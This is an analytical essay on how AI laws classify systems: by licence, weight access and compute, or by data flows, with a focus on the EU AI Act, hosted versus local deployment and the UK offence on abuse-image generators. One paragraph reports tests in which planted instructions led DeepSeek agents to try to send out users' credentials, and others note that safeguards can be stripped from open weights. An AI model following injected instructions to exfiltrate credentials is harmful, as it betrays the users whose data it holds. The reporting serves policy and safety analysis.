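# Classifying AI systems in regulation: by properties of the artifact or by information flow

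## What the artifact and the information flow of an AI system are

Laws that cover artificial intelligence define their scope in different ways. Some rules depend on facts about the AI model itself, such as its licence, whether anyone can download it, and how much computing power its developer used to train it. Others depend on what moves between people and companies when somebody uses the model, such as a patient's record going to a server in another country. The EU AI Act (the European Union's general law on AI), privacy law, the confidentiality duties of lawyers and doctors, and US export controls all rely on one of these kinds of fact, and some rely on both.

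The difference matters even in ordinary work. Suppose a law firm wants an AI system to summarise a confidential letter from a client. Whether this is safe depends partly on which model the firm picks and partly on where the letter goes.

### Models, weights and systems

The models behind chatbots are large calculations that take in text and produce more text, a fragment at a time. The output depends on the input text and on the model's weights. *G7 Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (G7 digital ministers, 2026) defines weights as the "learned numerical parameters of an AI model produced through training". During training, a developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights step by step so that the model's predictions improve. The trained model consists of the finished weights and the code to run them. Both are stored in computer files, so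 anyone who has the files can make an identical copy.

Governments broadly agree on this. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, has a very similar definition of weights, taken from a 2023 executive order. There is less agreement on what makes a model "open", a term the G7 ministers concede remains contested.

Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) list what else a working product may include: standing instructions to the model, content filters, usage logs, and the chips and storage underneath. They want people to distinguish open models from open systems. The distinction matters because a company can take weights (the numbers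 that make up a model) that anyone can download and use them to build a chatbot with secret instructions and extensive logging.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the Act's terms. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. The provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses a system in its work. If the law firm buys a summarising tool, the tool's maker is the provider and the firm is the deployer.

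### Hosted and local deployment

A computer needs both the letter and the weights to produce the summary, so the firm either copies the weights to the computer that holds the letter or sends the letter to a computer that holds the weights.

In local deployment, the firm brings the weights to the letter by running the model on its own machines. With a hosted model, the firm sends the letter to weights on someone else's servers. It might type the text into a website, or its software might send the text through an API, a connection by which one program sends requests to another. In a halfway arrangement, often called "self-hosting", the firm downloads the weights and loads them onto servers it rents from a cloud company. The model's developer then receives no data, but the model is still hosted because the letter sits on another company's machines.

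Local deployment lets the letter stay within the firm but doesn't guarantee that it will. The program around the model may report usage data to its maker or send part of the letter to a search engine, so somebody has to check whether it does either.

With this in place, the two central terms are easy to state. An **artifact property** is a fact about the model or chip itself that stays the same wherever anyone uses it. The licence is one, and so are the availability of the weights and the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that the developer used to train the model. (Basdevant and colleagues would separate the weights, a component, from the licence, an attribute of that component. A developer can reissue the same weights under a new licence without altering a single number. But neither fact depends on who is using the model, or where.)

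An **information flow** is the movement of data, outputs or computing service from one party to another, under stated conditions, when someone uses a system. A full description includes the sender, the recipient, what moves, and what the recipient may do with it, such as keep it, read it, train on it or pass it on. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy as contextual integrity uses a similar list. The summary that comes back to the firm is also a flow. So is the computing power a company receives when it rents time on a chip in another country, even though the chip never moves.

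Openness is a property of the artifact. The G7 ministers treat it as a spectrum with four named grades, from full release of weights, code and training data to release of weights under a restrictive licence. They place a model on this spectrum according to its use restrictions, weights, deployment code, training code and training data. These are all facts about what the developer released and on what terms, so a firm could know all of them without knowing who will receive its client's letter.

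### Four ways to summarise one letter

The firm's realistic options include two that use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and two that use a closed model, whose developer does not release the weights.

| | Narrower flow | Wider flow |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight model** | *On the firm's own machines.* Nobody outside the firm receives the letter, provided the surrounding software sends nothing out. | *On the developer's servers.* The developer receives the letter, may train on it, and may share it with affiliates, contractors and authorities. |
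| **Closed model** | *Under a business contract that bars training on inputs and limits retention.* The developer receives the letter to process it, then keeps it for a limited time or not at all, with exceptions. | *On a consumer account.* The developer receives the letter and may train on it unless the user opts out. |

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers its models in both of the open-weight arrangements. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, by the law professor Théodore Christakis, explains that an organisation that downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers sends nothing to China. If the organisation uses DeepSeek's own chat service instead, its data is covered by DeepSeek's privacy policy, which was updated in February 2026 and provides for collecting and storing personal data in China. The policy lists user input among the data used to train DeepSeek's models, and permits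 sharing with service providers, other companies in its group and public authorities. Data can also be exposed by accident. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database that held chat histories.

Some risks come with the weights, though. Christakis cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ran DeepSeek's weights locally and had the models carry out tasks on a computer as agents. When testers planted malicious instructions in the text that the models read, the most robust DeepSeek model tried to send out users' login credentials in 37% of cases, against an average of 4% for the American models. A firm that lets a local model open incoming letters and send e-mail takes on that risk no matter who owns the server, because a weakness in the artifact could create an information flow that nobody agreed to.

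For closed models, the information flow depends largely on the contract. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company trains ChatGPT further on individual users' conversations unless they opt out. By default, it does not train on data from customers of its business products. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), eligible API customers can also have their prompts and the model's responses discarded once a request has been processed. In all these cases the data still goes to OpenAI or its contractors, but the contract determines how long they keep it and what they may do with it.

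Even "a business contract" is too loose a description, because the terms can vary with the model. In June 2026 Anthropic, a rival developer, kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, with no zero-retention option, though eligible customers could still have zero retention for its older models. Customers who bought access through another company's cloud could not avoid this. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, listed data sharing with the provider as the only permitted setting for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies' policies. Anthropic has since announced that customers will be able to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, in phases starting in autumn 2026.

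Even under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic may store inputs and outputs when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its automated safety checks. Litigation can also delay deletion. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats and API content within 30 days, but the *New York Times* and other plaintiffs suing it demanded that it retain this material.

So the firm can't tell who gets the letter from whether a model is open or closed. A firm that chose DeepSeek's chat service because the model is open would expose its client more than a firm that used a closed model under a zero-retention contract. Openness does matter in one way, because open weights let organisations run a model locally when their data is too sensitive to share. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, counts this as a benefit of open weights for healthcare and national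 security. The artifact makes that information flow possible, but someone still has to set it up.

### Triggers and proxies

A trigger is the fact that makes a legal duty apply. Speed is a familiar trigger in road law. Lawmakers want to prevent deaths and injuries on town streets, but nobody can measure beforehand how dangerous a particular drive will be, so they forbid driving above a set speed, such as 50 km/h. Speed is a proxy, a measurable fact that a rule uses in place of the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

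A careful driver doing 55 on an empty, straight road at dawn breaks the speed limit but endangers almost nobody. The limit is over-inclusive because it catches cases like this that lack the harm. It is also under-inclusive because it misses some cases that have the harm, such as a driver who keeps to the limit by doing 45 past a school in thick fog and may well kill someone. Both are examples of misclassification, where the result under the rule's trigger differs from the one its purpose requires. Lawmakers accept such errors because both cameras and drivers can read a car's speed.

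Using a proxy is therefore not a flaw in itself. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) accepts that the law uses proxies all the time, but criticises training compute as a poor proxy for triggering regulation. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that proxies can stack up. Training compute stands in for what a model can do, which stands in for the risk it poses, and each layer makes it easier for a rule to drift away from its purpose.

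*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) uses a driving analogy to argue for looking at how AI is used. A heavy pickup truck driven slowly through town by an experienced driver is safer than a small Fiat that a teenager drives at 90 mph, and the same speed limit applies to both. The analogy shows that facts about the machine can be a poor guide to danger, but not that lawmakers can do without them, because road law also has plenty of rules about the vehicle. A lorry driver needs a special licence, and a car must have working brakes however gently its owner drives.

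The law firm's regulator would face the same difficulty. If it allowed only open-weight models for client letters, the firm could paste a letter into DeepSeek's chat service but couldn't use a closed model under a zero-retention contract. If it instead banned sending client letters to any outside company, that would rule out both, but it wouldn't prevent a local model from leaving a filing deadline out of its summary.

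### Purpose and company as triggers

Two other triggers are easy to mistake for these. One is the purpose for which someone uses a system, which people confuse with information flow because both depend on how the system is used. But the purpose can change while the flow stays the same. The firm might use one hosted model, under one contract, to summarise the client's letter on Monday and to decide which job applicants to reject on Tuesday. On both days, personal documents go to the same company on the same terms. But the European Commission gives systems that assess whether somebody can get a certain job as an example of "high-risk" AI, alongside those that decide on loans and medical treatment. The Act relies heavily on "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

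The other is the size or identity of the company. It can be confused with the artifact, partly because a name like "DeepSeek" can mean a firm, an app or a family of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a company-based trigger for the most advanced AI, and their sample text would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on a defined kind of AI research. Such a developer may sell both consumer accounts and zero-retention contracts, so the law firm can't tell from the developer's budget how the letter will be handled.

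Laws and bills often mix these triggers. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, but they can also consider its number of registered users, a measure of its reach. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. A law's duties can also extend beyond the thing that triggers them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a statute could use a property of one model to bring a company under regulation, then impose duties on everything risky that the company does.

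Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, advise lawmakers to identify the harm precisely before they choose whom to regulate. "Privacy" alone is too coarse, so they distinguish the risk from developers collecting personal information to build AI, the exposure of information while people use AI, and the use of AI to watch people. The law firm's client could suffer all three. A developer may have scraped her details from the web, the firm may enter her letter into an AI system, and the police may run her photograph through a face-recognition system. Running the summariser locally keeps the letter in the office but doesn't prevent the scraping or the face-recognition search. A rule-maker therefore has to ask separately for each harm which fact should trigger the duty.

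## The licence as a legal test

The licence is probably the easiest artifact property to check. Developers usually publish it next to the weights, and a regulator can read it in a few minutes without testing the model. The EU AI Act requires less regulatory paperwork from developers who release a model under an open-source licence. Whether that is sensible depends partly on how well these licences, which programmers devised for software, suit model weights.

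### What an open-source licence grants

Copyright law forbids copying or adapting someone else's program without permission. An open-source licence gives everyone that permission in advance, so anyone may use the program for any purpose, study it, change it and share it. The author can attach conditions, but only mild ones. For example, the MIT licence requires people to keep the copyright notice, and the GNU General Public License requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same licence.

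The right to study a program is valuable because programmers can read its source code. Weights are harder to learn from. All Things Open, a site about open-source technology, explains that source code contains explicit instructions, while training data influences a model through patterns. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model and train it further, but she can't learn why it refuses one request and grants another by reading billions of numbers. Knowing what data the developer used and how the training went would help, but a licence that covers only the weights doesn't give her that information.

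It is also unclear whether copyright covers weights at all, since nobody wrote them. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves software licences, leaves open whether weights are "free by their nature" or need a licence. If they are free, a developer who wants to forbid some use of a downloaded model would probably have to rely on a contract, which binds only the people who accepted it.

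In October 2024 the Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition, which deals with the missing data and code. The definition keeps the freedoms to use, study, modify and share, and adds a list of what the developer must supply:

- the weights and other parameters
- the complete code for training and running the system
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

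Developers have to describe all their training data, including where it came from and how they filtered it, and list any that other people can download or buy. They don't have to release data they can't share, such as medical records.

A release meets this definition if it comes with the weights, the code and a full description of the data, all on open terms. Weights released under the MIT licence with no account of the training data fail, as does a fully documented model whose licence forbids commercial use. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) sorts developers in a roughly similar way. It classes EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the research institute Ai2 as "mostly open", and Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral as "mostly closed", although all four let people download weights.

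### The relief in the EU AI Act

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models separately, and its relief for open-source releases is separate too.

Article 2(12), reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the entire Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as social scoring. Article 50 imposes transparency duties, such as disclosing deepfakes.

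These exceptions cover nearly everything the Act requires of a system. An open-source program that sorts job applications is still high-risk, and an open-source chatbot must still tell people they are talking to a machine. That leaves the exemption for systems like spam filters, on which the Act places hardly any duties anyway, apart from a general one to support AI literacy among staff. The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls the exemption surprisingly limited. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, agrees that the real exemptions are very narrow, and also complains that the Act rewards developers for making "openish" systems because it never precisely defines an open-source one.

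Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four open-source provisions, including a smaller exemption for suppliers. Normally, a company that builds a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with its component suppliers so that it gets the information it needs. Article 25(4) exempts people who publish tools or components, other than general-purpose models, under an open-source licence.

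The relief for models matters more. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties for providers of general-purpose models. Providers must write technical documentation for regulators and separate documentation for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) remove some of these duties if the licence is open-source and the provider publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information.

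| Duty | Ordinary model | Model that qualifies for the relief | Model with systemic risk, under any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative (providers outside the EU) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
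| Extra safety and security duties | No | No | Yes |

Openly licensed models still need a copyright policy and a training summary because an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether they respected copyright. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page gives this reason and also explains the last column. If a model presents a systemic risk, which the Act presumes above a certain level of training compute, an open licence is not a good enough reason to exempt its provider.

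*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left Articles 2(12), 53 and 54 unchanged and kept the suppliers' exemption when it reworded Article 25(4). It also added to the bans in Article 5, which apply even to systems released under an open-source licence. The new ban covers AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, it takes effect in December 2026.

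An open-source image generator can break the new rule even if its developer never meant it for such images. It does so if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical changes and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. When users find a way round the safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures, but regulators should consider how the developer released the system, including whether the release was open-source. This concession is sensible because a company that hosts an image generator can start blocking a workaround the day it learns of it, while a developer who has published the weights can't update the copies on other people's computers.

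### The Commission's tests for models

The phrase "free and open-source licence" is open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) narrow its meaning for models, but not for the systems in Article 2(12). The EU's Court of Justice could overrule the Commission's interpretation.

A licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of these rights is missing, the provider gets no relief. The European Commission (2025) gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

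- a limit to research or other non-commercial use
- a ban on passing on the model or its components
- a cap on users, such as a requirement to get another licence above a certain number of monthly users
- a requirement to buy a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

Providers can still ask for credit, or require people to share modified versions on similar terms. For security reasons, they can also check who is downloading the model, as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

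Restrictions on harmful uses are the difficult case. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Over a million had no licence, so their developers would fail the Commission's test even though anyone can download the files. Of the models with a licence, 61.5% used a standard open-source one and 12.1% used one with behavioural restrictions. The restricted group included Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and some of DeepSeek's models. Prominent families without such restrictions included Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's models and Microsoft's Phi.

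A licence with any of these restrictions would fail the Open Source AI Definition, which requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. The European Commission starts from much the same principle but allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The terms must also be proportionate and rest on objective criteria. A ban on using the model to attack power stations would presumably pass. A clause in the licence from BigScience, a research project, seems less likely to pass, because it forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Harassment may well threaten someone's fundamental rights, but disparaging a restaurant doesn't. The Commission doesn't explain in its guidelines what happens to a licence that mixes acceptable restrictions with excessive ones.

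Such clauses may not stop anyone either. McDuff and colleagues support behavioural licences but concede that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking". A developer could therefore lose the relief over a clause it has no practical way to enforce.

The provider must also not charge for the model. Selling licences to businesses while letting academics use the model for free counts as charging, and so does making people buy technical support to get access. It also counts if the provider offers the model only on its own website and users must pay or look at advertisements. A provider can sell support, added features or a premium version, as long as people can still use the open model freely without buying anything. Transactions between microenterprises, the smallest class of business, don't count as charging either.

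The guidelines treat personal data like payment. A provider loses the relief if people must provide personal data to access or use the model, unless it uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. For example, a provider that required an e-mail address for marketing before download would lose the relief. This is the only part of the licence test that depends on an information flow.

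### Three releases

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, although it had put use restrictions on some earlier models. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through an API, but this doesn't count as charging for R1, because anyone can download the weights. If DeepSeek publishes enough information on how to use the model, and R1 doesn't count as a systemic-risk model, the company doesn't need technical documentation or an EU representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary.

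The licence for Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, requires companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to ask Meta for a separate licence. The clause applies to very few companies, but the Commission lists this kind of restriction as disqualifying, so Meta must provide the full set of documents.

Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5 only as a paid hosted service and doesn't publish the weights, so the model fails on both counts, whatever its terms of service allow users to do. The company would still get no relief if it made the model free on its website and funded it with advertising. DeepSeek and Anthropic both earn money by running models for customers, but DeepSeek's customers have a free alternative.

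Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including the two older models, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties already apply to newer models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Is the relief justified?

The EU gives its reasons in Recital 102, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102* page. Open-source releases can help research and innovation, and they offer "significant growth opportunities" for the EU's economy. They are already transparent if the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Supporters often add that open models reduce the power of the few companies that dominate AI.

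Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at Ai2, rejects special treatment for open models because giving away a model doesn't make it acceptable to copy books unlawfully or violate someone's privacy to build it. Atkinson finds little evidence that open models benefit society more than closed ones, and argues that they can reinforce existing power structures. Instead, Atkinson proposes a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research, with strict conditions.

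Much of this argument is irrelevant to the EU's exemption, which doesn't excuse unlawful copying or privacy violations. Open providers must still meet both copyright-related duties, and data protection law applies to them as it does to anyone else. They are exempt from documentation and from appointing a representative, so the relevant question is whether an open release makes these unnecessary.

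For companies that build on the model, publication mostly makes up for the missing documents. The provider must publish the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means of integrating it, which is a large part of what those documents would contain. Publication does less for regulators. Their version of the documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, none of which is visible in the weights. Regulators can run their own tests and demand information, but they lose the right to a file that the provider has already prepared. Publishing the weights also doesn't give them a representative in the EU, whom they may still want to contact about a missing copyright policy.

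The research argument is stronger in principle. Atkinson accepts that researchers benefit from open models, since they can repeat an experiment on the same model years later or study its internal workings. Oddly, under the Commission's test, a laboratory loses the relief if it releases its model for research use only, while a company that lets everybody use its model commercially keeps it. Atkinson's safe harbour would do almost the opposite. Some laboratories won't need the relief, because a separate exclusion covers models made solely for scientific research. The Commission's approach makes more sense if the aim is to help European start-ups, because they can't build a product on a research-only model.

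Atkinson has a point about competition, since several of the best-known open-weight families come from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which hardly need help against incumbents. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala makes the related point that an openly licensed system can stay out of reach for people who lack the data, computing infrastructure and expertise to run it. But a small firm that can rent a server gains a supplier that can't cut it off, and that seems worth something even if that supplier is a large company like Meta.

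Kazeeva makes the opposite criticism, that the Act discourages people from contributing to open-source projects based in Europe. The same relief is unlikely to be both a serious loophole and no help at all. Since it removes only three duties, and none for the riskiest models, it probably helps small developers a little and disadvantages regulators a little. It is hardest to justify for large companies, which could easily afford to write the documents.

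### One clause, different duties

If Meta deleted the user cap from Llama 4's licence, and the rest of the licence passed the Commission's tests, Meta would no longer have to write technical documentation for regulators or for the companies that build on the model. The weights would be identical, so the model would answer every question in the same way and be just as useful to a fraudster.

If the relief is meant to avoid duplicating public information, denying it because of the cap is a misclassification, since the cap doesn't hide anything. The rule is then over-inclusive, because it requires documents from Meta only when the cap is in place. If the relief is meant to encourage developers to grant more freedom, the result is easier to defend, because it gives Meta a reason to drop the cap. The EU gives both reasons for the relief, and they support different conclusions here.

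A developer can gain or lose the relief by editing one sentence of the licence, without any new training or testing. The licence is therefore a reasonable trigger for duties about sharing and reuse, which its wording affects, but a poor one for duties about what a model can do.

The licence is an even worse guide to confidentiality. The MIT licence lets the law firm copy R1, modify it and sell the result, but it doesn't mention client letters. Its terms are therefore the same whether the firm runs the model in its own office or uses DeepSeek's chat service. The Commission's rule on personal data probably wouldn't apply to the chat service either, because nobody has to use that service to get the model.

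Article 53 was never meant to protect client letters, so this isn't a flaw in the AI Act, but the firm or its regulator would be wrong to use the test for that purpose. A policy of "open-source models only" would reject Llama 4 running on the firm's own computer because the model's licence has a clause about companies with 700 million users.

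## Access to the weights as a legal test

What people can do with a model depends on whether they have its weights, regardless of what its licence allows. Llama 4 fails the European Commission's licence test because of its user cap, but people can still download it. Weights can also leak without any licence. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers for non-commercial work. About a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Anyone could then run the model, although most of those who did had no permission.

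A regulator who cares about reuse has good reason to treat both Llama models differently from DeepSeek's R1, which has an MIT licence. If the concern is misuse, the regulator would group all three together, since a fraudster would ignore the licence.

### From closed to downloadable

Between a secret model and a public one there are several intermediate arrangements, and the developer gives up a little more control with each.

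| Who has access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's staff | Nothing | Everything |
| Users of a hosted service | Send inputs and receive outputs | Monitor use, block users, change or withdraw the model |
| Customers who can adapt a hosted model | Train their own variant on the developer's servers | The same, and also check the customers' training data |
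| A few partners who hold the weights | Run the model, and alter it if their contract allows | Enforce the contract and rely on the partners' security |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Run, copy and alter the model | Publish a newer version |

The G7 ministers' four grades of openness all belong in the last row, because even the most restrictive involves releasing the weights. Basdevant and colleagues found that earlier attempts to define openness used a gradient, a score or a plain division into open and closed. A gradient describes models better, but a legal duty either applies or it doesn't, so legislators have to draw a line. The EU draws it at the last row in its relief for open-source models. A rule about misuse might reasonably start one row earlier, since the first Llama model leaked after Meta shared it with selected researchers.

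The leak also shows that access can change without any decision by the developer. This complicates the proposal in *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) for national databases of the most advanced models. Developers would report each model's "open-source status", size and training compute, and check the entry twice a year. The registry would need to record the licence and the availability of the weights separately, and its operators would need to learn of a leak well before the next six-monthly check.

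### What changes after release

A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Meta asked websites to remove copies of the leaked Llama model, but people kept sharing it. If a developer discovers after release that its model is good at something dangerous, it can do little more than delete its own copy and warn people.

When people download a model and run it themselves, the developer also can't see what they do with it or cut off their access. A company that hosts a model can look for suspicious patterns in the requests and close an account.

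Finally, people who hold the weights can remove the safeguards. They can undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests, and they can run the model without the separate programs that hosted services often add to filter inputs and outputs. Basdevant and colleagues accordingly treat safety measures as an attribute of the whole system rather than of the model. A developer's good record with its own chatbot is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when others run the same weights.

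Much of this is good for the law firm, because the developer can't withdraw the model during a case, replace it overnight with one that summarises differently, or read the client's letter.

### How much risk open weights add

None of this proves that releasing weights makes the world much more dangerous. The useful measure is marginal risk, the extra harm people can do with the open model beyond what they could already do with closed models, older open models and the internet. In 2024 Basdevant and colleagues reported that some researchers wanted to restrict access to open models because of threats such as disinformation and non-consensual intimate images, while others thought a wider set of policies would reduce the marginal risk more effectively and keep the benefits.

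OpenAI ran one of the more direct tests before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model further, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as they could at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. In biology it was at most slightly better than other companies' open-weight models.

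This result is somewhat reassuring about that release, but less than it seems. OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had an interest in the answer. The comparison was also about ability, but a criminal who uses o3 has to get past its refusals and OpenAI's monitoring. The altered gpt-oss model has neither, so it might be more useful even though it is less capable. Both models are now well behind what developers offer, so the result doesn't establish what effect a release would have today.

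Another problem with comparing each new model to those already available is that the baseline only rises, because nobody can withdraw released weights. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds little risk beyond the last one, but after ten such releases the total increase may be large. A regulator who uses marginal risk should probably also compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do two years earlier.

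Closed models can also do a lot of damage. In January 2026 people were using Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot, to make sexualised pictures of real women and, in some cases, of children. They didn't need access to the weights to do this, because xAI's safeguards were poor. But xAI could restrict the feature once the outcry began, because every request went through its servers.

The case that open weights add risk is stronger for child sexual abuse images. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, offenders adapt off-the-shelf AI models to make such images, sometimes of a particular child, and sell the adapted models to each other at a significant profit. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse material online, found a web page linking to adapted models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. People can share such a model only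 if they have its weights, and no reputable hosting company would knowingly run it for them.

The amount of material is also growing. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up 14% on the previous year (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The number of videos in that total rose from 13 to 3,443. *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* reports that the charity found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. These figures count what the charity found, and they don't separate images made with open-weight models from those made with hosted ones. They show that the problem is getting worse, but not what share of it a ban on releasing weights would have prevented.

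### Harm that stays on one computer

Rules based on information flow can't do much about a man who generates abuse images on his own computer with weights he has already downloaded. He sends no data to anyone, so a legislator who judged AI systems only by where data goes would rank his among the safest.

Some information flows do occur in such a case, since he had to obtain the weights and may later share the images. But he may have obtained them through an ordinary download of a model with many lawful uses, and he has already used a real child's face by the time he shares an image. According to the government's factsheet, offenders also use AI images to groom and blackmail children.

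The law can also target the images themselves. In the UK it is already a crime to make, possess or distribute them, whether they come from a camera or an AI model. But before the 2026 Act, a person could lawfully own or sell a model adapted to produce them, so police who found the model but no images would have had little to charge the owner with.

### The UK offence

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes this gap with an offence that covers the generator. Sections 72 to 74 prohibit making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images or in facilitating their creation. They also prohibit possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

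The definition of "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. A file of weights is information in electronic form, so the offence covers the weights even without software to run them. Services count too, so the offence also covers an offender who keeps the model on a server and sells access. The wording doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, and the licence is irrelevant.

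The test is what somebody made or adapted the model for. This is close to an artifact property, because an adapted model stays adapted whichever computer it is on, and the prosecution doesn't have to show that the defendant ever ran it. Many countries treat a counterfeiter's printing plates similarly, even if nobody has printed a note with them. But nobody can read a model's purpose directly from its weights, so prosecutors may need other evidence, such as the training images, the file name or an advertisement offering the model for sale.

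The purpose element protects ordinary developers. An image model built for making pictures in general isn't "made or adapted" for abuse, even if it can produce abuse images. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The statute doesn't include that assurance, however, and a court might have to decide whether the offence covers a developer who strips the safeguards from a general model and promotes it where offenders gather.

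People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they prove that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. Someone who received one without asking also has a defence if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Internet companies that store users' files, which would presumably include model-sharing websites, are not liable if they didn't know about the generator and removed it promptly on finding out. So the offence gives these sites a reason to act on reports, but not to search every upload.

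The offence varies slightly within the UK. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, it also covers generators of certain non-photographic images, such as drawings. Scotland's version covers only generators of photographs and images that look like photographs.

The offence does not cover a general model with weak safeguards, even though it may produce the same images as an adapted one. The government is approaching that problem through testing. Safety researchers who test whether a model will generate abuse images risk committing a crime themselves. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government press release, announced powers to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to run these tests. For an open-weight model, the tests are most useful before release.

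The offence may not be in force yet. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, and only certain provisions came into force in June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August the official text still marked the image-generator sections as "prospective", meaning they had no legal effect. Most of the Act starts only when ministers set a date.

### The EU prohibition

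The EU's ban on systems that generate abuse material or non-consensual intimate images has applied since 2 December 2026. It concerns AI systems and what companies do with them. As the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* puts it, nobody may "place on the market, put into service, or use" such a system, although national law may recognise a right to do so in the case of abuse material. (The UK deals with adult images separately, and the Home Office published police guidance on those offences in October 2026, in the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).)

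The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) lists three ways a company could break the rule provisionally agreed in May: selling a system for the purpose of making the prohibited content, selling one without reasonable safety measures, or using one to make the content. The UK offence closely matches the first but includes no duty to have safety measures. A start-up that launches a general image app and forgets to add safeguards could therefore violate the EU ban without committing the UK offence.

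Conversely, the UK offence covers a man who keeps an adapted model on his laptop for his own use, because possessing it is enough. The EU rule doesn't mention possession, and the AI Act's duties don't extend to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so only national criminal law would apply to him. The policy professor Philip Haynes observes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* (2026) that the ban puts more responsibility on deployers. This is true of businesses, but the typical offender at home isn't a deployer under the Act.

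Bare weights are a harder case because the AI Act distinguishes models from systems. Someone who uploads an adapted model as a plain file could argue that they haven't placed an AI system on the market. A regulator might reply that the file has no realistic use except in an AI system. The British drafters avoided this argument by covering information in electronic form.

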